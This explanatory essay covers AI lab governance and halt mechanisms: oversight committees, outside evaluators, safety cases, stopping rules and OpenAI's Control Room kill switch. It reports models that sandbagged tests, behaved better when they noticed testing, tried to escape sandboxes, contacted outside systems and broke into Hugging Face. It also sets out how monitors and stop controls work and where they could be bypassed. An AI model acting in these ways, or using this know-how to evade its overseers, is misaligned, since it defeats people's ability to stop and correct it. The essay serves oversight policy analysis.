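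The memorandum is less clear about what would happen if OpenAI tried to weaken the SSC. It states that the committee "will continue to have" its halting power, but it also requires OpenAI to notify California before any material change to the committee's authority. OpenAI could argue that it may make such a change as long as it gives notice, while the state could reply that the promise still holds despite the notice rule.

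Critics disagree about how much these arrangements are worth. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had campaigned against the plan, calls the final version a substantial improvement on the original proposal and singles out the power to halt a release. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the coalition, told Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* that the nonprofit's power to dismiss the corporation's directors was much weaker than it looked. At the time the two boards had the same members except for Kolter, so the directors would have had to dismiss themselves. OpenAI promised Delaware that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, would not serve on the corporation's board. That helps, but two directors are still a small minority of the nonprofit's board. The Philadelphia Inquirer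 (2025) quotes another critic, Robert Weissman, who calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that the nonprofit has ever imposed its values on the business.

California has since sued OpenAI over the breach of Hugging Face. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the suit on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that he wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones. The changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026)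 adds that he is asking for $2,500 per violation. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

Bonta filed the suit four months after the breach, and the court has yet to rule. Litigation can't stop a test that is going wrong, though it can make a company more careful about its next one.

### Doubts about Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has some explicit powers under the company's safety policy, but most of its influence comes from electing directors. Critics have long doubted that it would use this influence. In the trust's early years they complained that it had chosen only one director when it was entitled to choose more, and that none of its trustees had technical expertise in AI. Later appointments may have answered some of these complaints. A large enough majority of investors can also change the arrangement.

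A more lasting doubt is whether the elected directors may act against stockholders' financial interests. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, said in 2024 that even directors chosen by the LTBT owe duties to the company's stockholders. These duties probably would not stop the board from dismissing the chief executive, or supporting an expensive halt against his wishes, even if this would badly hurt profits. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so directors who had properly weighed the stockholders' interests against the public's could defend such a decision in court.

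Still, OpenAI's directors have an easier legal position because they are not allowed to consider stockholders' financial interests when they decide a safety matter. Anthropic could adopt the same rule, which would give the trustees' appointees a clear answer to an investor who objects to a halt and would impose no burden until someone needed to use it.

### What laws and the White House accord require

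Most other outside rules regulate how a company decides and leave the decision to the company. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most demanding about internal organisation. A signatory must judge a model's risks acceptable before proceeding with it. It must also assign responsibility for managing those risks across the organisation, from the board down, and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. These resources help a reviewer who would otherwise depend on the project team for testing. But the code doesn't require a company to give any reviewer a veto, and the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The EU's AI Act separately allows the European Commission to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so an outside body can order a halt in the EU.

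California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework requires the head of safety's signature before any model launches, launching without it breaks the law. If the framework leaves launch decisions to the chief executive, she can approve a launch alone and still comply. The law therefore makes strong promises more credible, but also gives companies a reason to make weaker ones.

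New York's RAISE Act builds on the Californian law, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not affected the halts of 2026.

KTVU describes Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. Auditors can check whether a company follows its published framework, which someone who only reads the framework can't do. But requiring an audit doesn't by itself require the auditor's approval before a launch. If an auditor finds in March that a company skipped its own review before launching in January, the auditor can expose the bypass, and fear of exposure may prevent another, but it is too late to stop the January launch.

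The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has the widest membership but the least force. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed it. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord also provides for a board committee. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles that the companies will follow voluntarily. Each company can choose its own auditor, and nobody can sue it under the accord for ignoring the auditor's findings.

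### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had promised more than this two weeks earlier. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with about the same access as an employee, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Outside testers had usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

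Evaluators are now in place at Anthropic, and OpenAI has signed its first contracts. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe the terms:

| Company and evaluator | Task | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with offices, company hardware and internal systems; no access to customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture; publishes without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
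| Anthropic: SecureBio | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic: Faculty (Accenture) | Evaluate models and test their safeguards | Early stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports, subject to redactions |
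| OpenAI: METR | Look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | One run only; a broader assessment of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Examine the quality of the company's alignment tests | Six weeks; may not publish results about models used only internally |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Analyse the internal workings of models in training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

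Under these terms, none of the evaluators can stop a training run or a release; they can only report. Anthropic presents this as a deliberate division of labour, insisting in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to what the two chief executives promised. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. OpenAI's contracts fall well short of that promise. As thezvi notes, they are brief pilots, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That last omission matters most for halts, because an evaluator who studies one training run may learn a lot about the model but nothing about whether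 the chief executive overruled a reviewer. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI declines to confirm it.

The companies have strong reasons to limit what evaluators publish, and some are legitimate. For example, a description of how to defeat a safeguard could help an attacker. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control, weeks after Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings without it. Anthropic disputes that this describes all its negotiations, and OpenAI denies seeking approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic's terms with METR suggest that it did make concessions.

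Money is another way to influence an evaluator. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture wouldn't meet. Anthropic's criteria in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rule out evaluators who hold shares in the company they evaluate.

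Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, remaining employees may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders.

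Reporting can still be useful. After three weeks of testing at each company, METR found new vulnerabilities in the systems that both use to monitor their internal AI agents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report does not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers objected that the company had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. An approver should know about such weaknesses before signing, but METR first published its review in May, about three months after the date of the report. The review also didn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

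Anthropic's policy also provides for a yearly outside review of whether the company has followed its own procedures. The reviewer could discover from the records that a model went into use without the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval. But the reviewer might not object if the officer had approved the model on poor evidence, because the company would still have followed its procedures.

Giving evaluators a veto would solve the problem of timing, but it would give a company that chooses its evaluators more reason to choose lenient ones. An evaluator who had approved a launch would also later have to assess her own decision. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) asks for less than a veto, namely that findings carry weight in actual decisions. A company could achieve this with a rule that an evaluator's written objection suspends a launch until the board, or a committee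 such as the SSC, has answered it in writing. The evaluator could then delay a launch but not prevent it, and the chief executive could not ignore the report and proceed.

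## Setting the conditions that start and end a halt

A reviewer with the power to stop a project still needs a rule for when to use it. Otherwise every worrying test result leads to an argument about how much evidence is enough, and the project team usually has more people to argue its case than the reviewer does. A company can settle much of this in advance by deciding who has to prove what, which events start a halt, and what the team must show before work resumes.

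### Two defaults

The default can be that work continues unless someone shows that it is dangerous, or that work waits until someone shows that it is safe. The choice matters mainly when the evidence is thin, because the default then decides the outcome.

The reviewers of the model that writes attack code against hospital networks might instead have time for only 100 attempts before the launch, and see 2 succeed. The company's limit is 1 in 100. A model with a true success rate of exactly 1% would produce two or more successes in about 26% of such tests, so the reviewers haven't proved that this one exceeds the limit. They haven't shown that it meets the limit either, because the result is compatible with any true rate from about 0.4% to 6%. The model therefore launches on Monday if the reviewers must prove it dangerous, but not if the team must prove it safe.

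The default also determines who does the testing. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 attempts with no successes, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A team that can launch unless the reviewers prove danger has no reason to run those attempts and may be better off not knowing the result, while a team that must prove safety first has a strong reason to run them quickly. This is probably the best argument for making work wait, since the team wants to launch and has the staff and computing power to run the tests.

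The main objection to making work wait until it is shown to be safe is that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe in every use, so a reviewer could always ask for another test. A company with this default therefore has to state what evidence would be enough. Otherwise, the default amounts to a ban that lasts until the reviewer stops asking for tests.

Sean Heelan, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, accuses OpenAI of having the wrong default, because it assumes that its training must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks it should train only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure, and that any difficulty in giving that guarantee is the lab's problem. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, similarly argued that finding problems after release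 "guarantees periodic failures" and that AI companies should operate more like nuclear power plants, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*.

OpenAI's leaders now accept the stricter default in principle. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose that developers show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

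A draft federal bill by Anthropic, which leaked in 2026, put the burden of proof on the government. As Wiblin describes it in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the government could halt a training run only by persuading a court that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Wiblin doubts that even a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would clearly qualify. Government orders are coercive and officials may misuse them, which are reasons to require more proof from a government than from an internal reviewer. But the government would know less about the model than the company does, so the company would nearly always win when the evidence was thin.

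A company can set different defaults for different work. A small experiment in a sealed environment can reasonably continue until someone finds a problem, because stopping it later undoes most of the harm. Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, so the default should be to wait. OpenAI already defaults to pausing in some cases. When its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

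### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI has published three triggers for a halt since April 2025. They differ in what the company must show before work can continue and who judges it.

| Trigger | What stops the work | What lets it continue | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Critical" threshold (April 2025) | A finding that the model has reached Critical capability | A written standard for safeguards, and safeguards that meet it | The SAG assesses; the CEO or a delegate decides |
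| Review between stages (November 2026) | The model hasn't passed the review for the next stage | Protections that suffice for the model's abilities and its new access | Not named; the SAG may review the decision |
| Safety case for training (September 2026) | A senior leader vetoes the run | An argument that all the reviewing leaders accept | The research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist |

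A capability threshold describes an ability that would make a model much more dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Under the framework, OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

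Starting a halt depends on judgement as well as test scores. OpenAI sets pass marks, called indicative thresholds, before running its automated tests. The SAG considers the scores together with all the other evidence, including how sound the tests were, so a high score doesn't automatically start a halt. A low score isn't conclusive either. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways of prompting it. If a model seems to be sandbagging, meaning that it does worse in tests than it could, OpenAI's guidance is to find a test that overcomes this or to assume a conservative upper bound on its ability.

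Some thresholds may also trigger too late. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. By the time anyone could confirm this, the company would have had months of the acceleration that the halt was meant to prevent. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. It also has a leading indicator, an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists, but this is harder to measure.

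The restart condition is weaker than it first appears. Read literally, it lets OpenAI end the halt by writing down the missing standard. Another part of the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risks of a Critical model during development, so the sensible reading is that OpenAI must also meet the standard. But OpenAI sets that standard itself, and the framework gives the leadership that wants to resume the final say on whether the safeguards are good enough.

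OpenAI faced this problem with Astra in August 2026, when it considered its own framework outdated, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Help Net Security reported that some training and testing of Astra continued in environments that met new security standards, while many other workloads stayed paused until engineers had moved them to such environments, starting with safety and alignment work. For its largest planned training run, OpenAI wanted more evidence about the model itself, and used smaller runs to study its behaviour and check the safeguards.

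This workload-by-workload approach has an advantage over a single switch, because halting everything would also stop the research needed to end the halt. But the approach gives a lot of power to the people who approve each exception, and dozens of small approvals could restart most of a project before anyone had decided to restart it.

### Reviews between stages

Under the safety reviews that OpenAI described in November 2026, the default is to wait before moving a model to its next stage. At each review, OpenAI asks whether the protections as a whole are enough for what the model can do and what it will be able to reach.

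The evidence has to change as the model's access grows. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a model can access. It tests the sandboxes by having its strongest models try to break out, reach the live internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains that once employees use a model, it may have access to the wider internet, internal messages and the company's code. The sandbox then provides little protection, and the company has to rely more on the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to do what people intend.

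OpenAI also examines how easy a model is to monitor. A model that writes "I will cheat on this test" in its reasoning before cheating is easier to catch than one that cheats without mentioning it. Ease of monitoring is useful evidence when deciding whether to restart because it affects every other safeguard. If a model is hard to monitor, a month without alarms is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

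OpenAI has not published pass marks for these reviews, so outsiders can't tell how much a team must improve the protections after its model fails, or check later whether the company lowered the standard. Reviews between stages also don't address dangers that appear during a stage. In September 2026, a model contacted an outside chatbot in the middle of training, long before any review for release. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with its models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

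### Safety cases for training

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

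The structure shows which claim each piece of evidence supports. Suppose a team wants to train the hospital-network model further by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards success. The main claim might be that the run won't harm anyone outside the company. The team could support it with three narrower claims: that the model can't leave its sandbox, that monitors would notice an attempt, and that staff could stop the run in time. Failed attempts by other models to escape their sandboxes would support the first claim but not the second, so a reviewer could ask for a separate test of the monitors.

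OpenAI published guidelines of this kind for frontier RL training on 29 September 2026. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, they call for several senior leaders to review each safety case, including the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of these leaders should be able to veto the run, whereas under the Preparedness Framework the head of safety could at most advise against it. The research leaders in charge of a run should also be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews should take this into account.

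Under the guidelines, developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block the run if this happens too often, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Otherwise, a model that behaves well only when it notices a test would appear safe.

A safety case also suggests a restart condition. If a model reaches the internet, the claim that it can't leave its sandbox is false, and the run should stay stopped until the team has repaired and retested the sandbox. The leaders who accepted the original safety case would then judge the revised one. The team would also have to explain why its original evidence was misleading, because the same mistake may have weakened its other claims.

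It is less clear how much of this OpenAI has put into practice. The guidelines cover only RL training, not internal use or release. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that, by mid-November, every research workload in which a model acts as an agent had to have an approved safety case. That is quick progress, but the value of an approval depends on the strength of the argument behind it and the independence of the person who gives it.

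thezvi thinks the guidelines would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is the reliance on lists. A team can answer every risk on a list and still miss the one that nobody thought of. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the power doesn't rest entirely with one level of management. And he wants an attempted escape to count as an incident even if the safeguards stop it. That last change would be cheap and would make halts start earlier, since a blocked attempt shows what the model would do if the safeguards failed.

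### Commitments that depend on rivals

All these conditions become harder to keep when a competitor ignores them. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable protections. The reasoning is that attackers would simply use the other model, so OpenAI's filters would prevent little harm. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then make the change only if:

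- it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to validate this.

The last condition prevents two companies with the same rule from lowering each other's standards, because each would have to keep its standard above the other's. A third company with no such rule could still lower the standard for both. The first condition is also easier to meet than it seems. Once one unprotected model is available, a second adds little to the risk and a third even less, so each company can truthfully say that its own contribution is small.

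Rivals can also affect the decision less visibly. When the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, among other factors. OpenAI doesn't repeat the three conditions there, so the SAG could give a rival's carelessness some weight in an ordinary recommendation without any public acknowledgement.

Anthropic made a larger change. Its original promise to pause did not ordinarily depend on what competitors were doing. Since February 2026, its policy has separated the protections the company plans to adopt regardless of what others do from a more ambitious set it recommends for the whole industry. Missing one of the stronger protections used to be a reason to stop, but Anthropic may now continue without it if other developers don't adopt it either, though it must discuss the gap in its Risk Reports.

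Anthropic defends this as a response to a collective-action problem, one that a company can't solve by acting alone. It gives three reasons.

First, a single company may be unable to implement some of the protections. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. Under the old approach, Anthropic might have had to pause without any means of meeting the condition for restarting. It could have defined the higher safety levels leniently enough to comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

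Second, Anthropic's thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't establish that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but evidence this uncertain persuaded few of them.

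Finally, governments have been slow to require the same protections of every company, so one that pauses alone still lets its least careful rivals set the pace. OpenAI has made a related complaint about its own pause in September 2026, saying it hurt the company's competitive position while it didn't know whether other labs were following comparable standards.

Critics reply that the original promise was valuable because it didn't depend on anyone else. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the company broke a promise that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He regards the new document as a plan, because Anthropic can change it at any time, and thinks outsiders can only trust the company's intentions. He also points out that if the industry-wide recommendations describe what it takes to be safe, a company that does less is by its own account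 not doing enough.

Thezvi raises another objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic's attempt to set an example from the front of the race also encourages its rivals to go faster. Each company's decision to continue then gives the others a reason to continue. He notes that Amodei accepts that a company could also set a good example from second place.

Anthropic's argument is strongest where a protection requires a government's help. It is much weaker where the company could build the protection itself in a few weeks, because such a short delay doesn't let a careless rival determine the future of AI. Ambiguous evidence doesn't clearly support the change either. If the rule were that work waits until someone shows it is safe, being unable to argue that the risk is low would be a reason to stop. Anthropic says it has cautiously applied the relevant safeguards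 in such cases, which is a reasonable middle course as long as the safeguards exist.

A condition about competitors can also favour caution. In September 2026 thezvi suggested that Anthropic, which he thought had a clear lead, hold back its next top models until the end of the year unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone else caught up. A leader loses less from a pause than a company that is behind, so a company could keep a promise to slow down while ahead.

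Shared thresholds would reduce the need for any of these clauses. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for developers to agree on common measures of progress and on the monitoring improvements needed before each threshold, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later and want to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI would make the first threshold depend on whether developers can monitor their models.

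Perplexity is appealing because it is a single number that improves as models do, but using it to decide who must stop has problems. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki acknowledges that labs' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits, so a company that suspects its rivals of misreporting their scores would be in the same position as before.

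### What a halt costs and what it prevents

A rough calculation can help a reviewer decide whether a particular halt is worthwhile. Halt if

p × L × r > C

where p is the chance that the suspected flaw is real, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of that loss the halt would prevent, and C is the cost of the delay.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reviewers think there is a 2% chance of a flaw that would cause $5 billion of damage, and that a halt would prevent 60% of that damage. The expected benefit of the halt is 0.02 × $5 billion × 0.6 = $60 million. If each day of delay costs $4 million, the halt is worthwhile only if it lasts less than 15 days.

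The answer is only as reliable as the estimate of p, which is usually the least certain number. If p could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, the benefit ranges from $15 million to $150 million, which could justify a halt of anywhere from under four days to more than five weeks. If the reviewer has to prove danger, the team will argue for the lowest figure, and the default will again determine which side prevails.

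The formula also treats r as fixed, although a longer halt may prevent more of the loss. Here p × L is $100 million, so each additional percentage point of r is worth $1 million. An extra day costs $4 million, so it is worthwhile only if it raises r by at least four percentage points. A day may easily do that if engineers need it to finish a filter, but probably not if it is spent waiting for another meeting.

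It is often better to begin with a short halt to find out whether the flaw is real. Suppose a reliable test takes three days and the delay costs $12 million. In the 2% of cases where the test finds the flaw, the company halts for another 14 days at a cost of $56 million, which adds about $1.1 million on average. The expected cost is therefore about $13 million, compared with $56 million for a two-week halt without testing first, and the expected benefit is the same. Real tests are less reliable, but a rule that offers only "launch" and "long halt" is still likely to waste money or discourage reviewers from halting at all.

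Suppose the company making the decision bears all of C but only 5% of L, through lawsuits and lost customers. The halt is then worth 5% of $60 million to the company, or $3 million, which is less than the cost of a single day. An executive could therefore calculate honestly and still make a bad decision for everyone else. Under the same assumptions, a 14-day halt would be worthwhile for the company only if p exceeded 37%, even though it is worthwhile for society at 2%.

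Making companies pay for the damage they cause would bring the two answers closer together. thezvi would accept some expected interference with outsiders if OpenAI could easily pay for the damage and did, but he treats damage without such a limit as a very different situation. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If the loss were $200 billion and the other numbers stayed the same, even a 1 in 2,000 chance that the flaw is real would give the 14-day halt a benefit of $60 million, enough to justify it. No test can reliably distinguish a risk of 1 in 2,000 from one of 1 in 20,000, so for harms on this scale a company should set its conditions for a halt in advance rather than rely on the formula when the decision arises.

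### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers have long experience of deciding when to stop a trial while evidence is still coming in. Many large clinical trials have a data monitoring board, a group of outside doctors and statisticians who see the results while the trial is running. The board can recommend stopping early if the treatment clearly works, if it does harm, or if the trial has little chance of showing anything. The trial's plan sets out beforehand when the board will look at the data and how strong the evidence must be each time to justify stopping.

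One reason to fix the rule in advance is that checking results repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose a treatment has no effect, and researchers use a test with a 5% chance of wrongly showing one. If they look five times at equal intervals and stop at the first positive result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. It would be about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) for five separate experiments, but it is lower here because each look includes all the earlier patients, so the results tend to agree.

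Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. With five looks, a significance level of about 1.6% at each one keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Another common rule requires overwhelming evidence at the first looks and close to the ordinary standard at the last. Boards often accept weaker evidence for stopping because of harm than for stopping because of benefit. Writing the rule beforehand also protects the board from pressure, since a sponsor who dislikes the result can't easily claim that the board changed its criteria midway.

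Drug trials are an imperfect comparison for AI models, partly because a model changes between tests as training continues and engineers add safeguards. A trial studies the same drug throughout, so each interim analysis adds evidence about one question. A model's good result in March may be weak evidence about the May version, and the company can't simply pool the results from the two versions.

The more serious mistake also differs between medical trials and model tests. The 14% figure concerns trials that wrongly conclude that a treatment works. If five tests of a safe model produce a false alarm, the company loses some days of work. Applying the medical correction would mean demanding stronger evidence at each test. That would reduce these delays but make the company more likely to miss a dangerous model, which is usually much worse.

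Repeated testing is more dangerous when a team keeps testing until the model passes. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck. If the team can run the test five times and count the best result, the chance of passing rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Even an honest team can do this, by finding a plausible fault with each test the model fails and never looking for one in the test it passes.

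Finally, unlike a drug in a trial, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Attackers also adapt to safeguards, and their prompts don't resemble a random sample of those in a test. More attempts of the same kind won't correct either problem, so the statistical confidence of a result can be much higher than anyone's real confidence in the model.

The medical practice of writing the rule first is still worth copying. Before testing the filter for the hospital-network model, the company could commit to 300 new attempts and allow a restart only if none succeeds. Every attempt would count, and if the engineers changed the filter after a failure, they would have to run another 300, using attacks they hadn't seen before.

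## Stopping running work before a committee can meet

Reviewers can spend a week deciding whether a filter works, because the model stays where it is in the meantime, but they don't have that long during an incident. Suppose the company is testing the hospital-network model at three on a Sunday morning when a monitor warns that the model may be contacting a real hospital. The only person on duty is a junior engineer. If she needs the head of safety's permission to stop the test, the model may keep its access for another hour while she tries to wake him.

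She knows much less than a committee would, so she will sometimes stop a test that was doing no harm. The team then loses a few hours of work, but it can start the test again. If she wrongly lets a test continue, the hospital may suffer irreversible damage. It therefore makes sense to let a junior employee or an automatic monitor stop the work on weak evidence, and to have someone with more knowledge and authority decide afterwards whether it may restart.

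### OpenAI's arrangements

OpenAI has published four arrangements that could stop work at short notice.

| Arrangement | Who may order a stop | Time allowed | What happens by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast track to the SAG (2023, kept in 2025) | The leadership, in coordination with the SAG's chair | None stated | Not stated |
| Monitor for long-running sessions (July 2026) | The monitor | None stated | The session waits for its user |
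| Paging of staff (August 2026) | The safety, security and research teams | 30 minutes to alert them, 30 more to rule out a false alarm | They pause the activity if still in doubt |
| Control Room (November 2026) | A person or a monitoring system | At most 35 seconds after the instruction | If Control Room fails, no job gets any model output |

The fast track is the oldest and slowest of these mechanisms. Under version 2 of its framework, OpenAI can ask the SAG to process a report urgently if a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, and the SAG's chair should coordinate with the leadership on any immediate reaction. The chair has no stated power to stop anything during those discussions. This could work for a danger that grows over days, such as a new prompting technique that makes a released model more dangerous, but it is of little use to an engineer who needs to halt work on a Sunday morning.

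The 30-minute paging rule mentioned earlier gives her a procedure to follow. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that a highest-priority alert goes to three teams at once, and that the activity may continue only if they "conclusively determine" that the alert is false. The activity should therefore stop if the research team thinks the alert is false but the security team isn't sure. The weakness of this arrangement is that each team may assume another is dealing with the alert.

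Control Room supplies the means of stopping. OpenAI announced it on 9 November 2026, after models under test had broken into outside systems earlier in the year. It controls inference, the running of a model to produce output, across the company's research computers. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) goes through the steps:

1. A researcher's job registers with Control Room, which links it to an approved safety case and gives it an identification number.
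2. Whenever the job wants output from a model, it sends that number along with its request.
3. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, asks Control Room whether the job still has permission.
4. If a person or a monitor has ordered a stop, Control Room answers no, and the engine refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of recent Control Room responses, which the engines use so they don't have to check every request with Control Room. An engine can therefore keep using a permission briefly after someone has withdrawn it. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

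The researcher's own program can keep running after a stop, but it gets nothing more from the model. Raj explains that OpenAI chose this design because its researchers write many different programs and change them often, and a bug in any of them could disable a stop button placed inside it. The company has far fewer inference engines to protect. However, a stop doesn't undo what the model has already done. If the model had started a script on another machine, that script would presumably keep running until someone found it.

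According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, if Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, every request is refused until it works again, which engineers call failing closed. If jobs could continue while the service was down, attacking Control Room would be the easiest way to avoid being stopped. But failing closed also means that an ordinary software fault can halt all the research that depends on the system, and researchers may then ask for a way around it. CIOL reports that OpenAI continuously checks for unauthorised inference engines that might bypass the system, though no independent assessment has established that it has closed every such route.

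Control Room covers research, and OpenAI has other ways to take down the models that serve ChatGPT's users. Control Room also cannot address a problem that no person or monitor notices.

### Where the time goes

Press coverage of Control Room concentrated on the 35 seconds that the last step takes, which is the least important part of the delay. If the alert takes the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allows and a person then needs 20 minutes to decide, the model stops after 50 minutes and 35 seconds. The last step accounts for about 1% of that time.

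Eliminating the 35 seconds would therefore make almost no difference. If the person decided in 5 minutes instead of 20, the total would fall to under 36 minutes. If the monitor ordered the stop itself, the total would fall to under 31 minutes, and only faster detection could reduce it much further.

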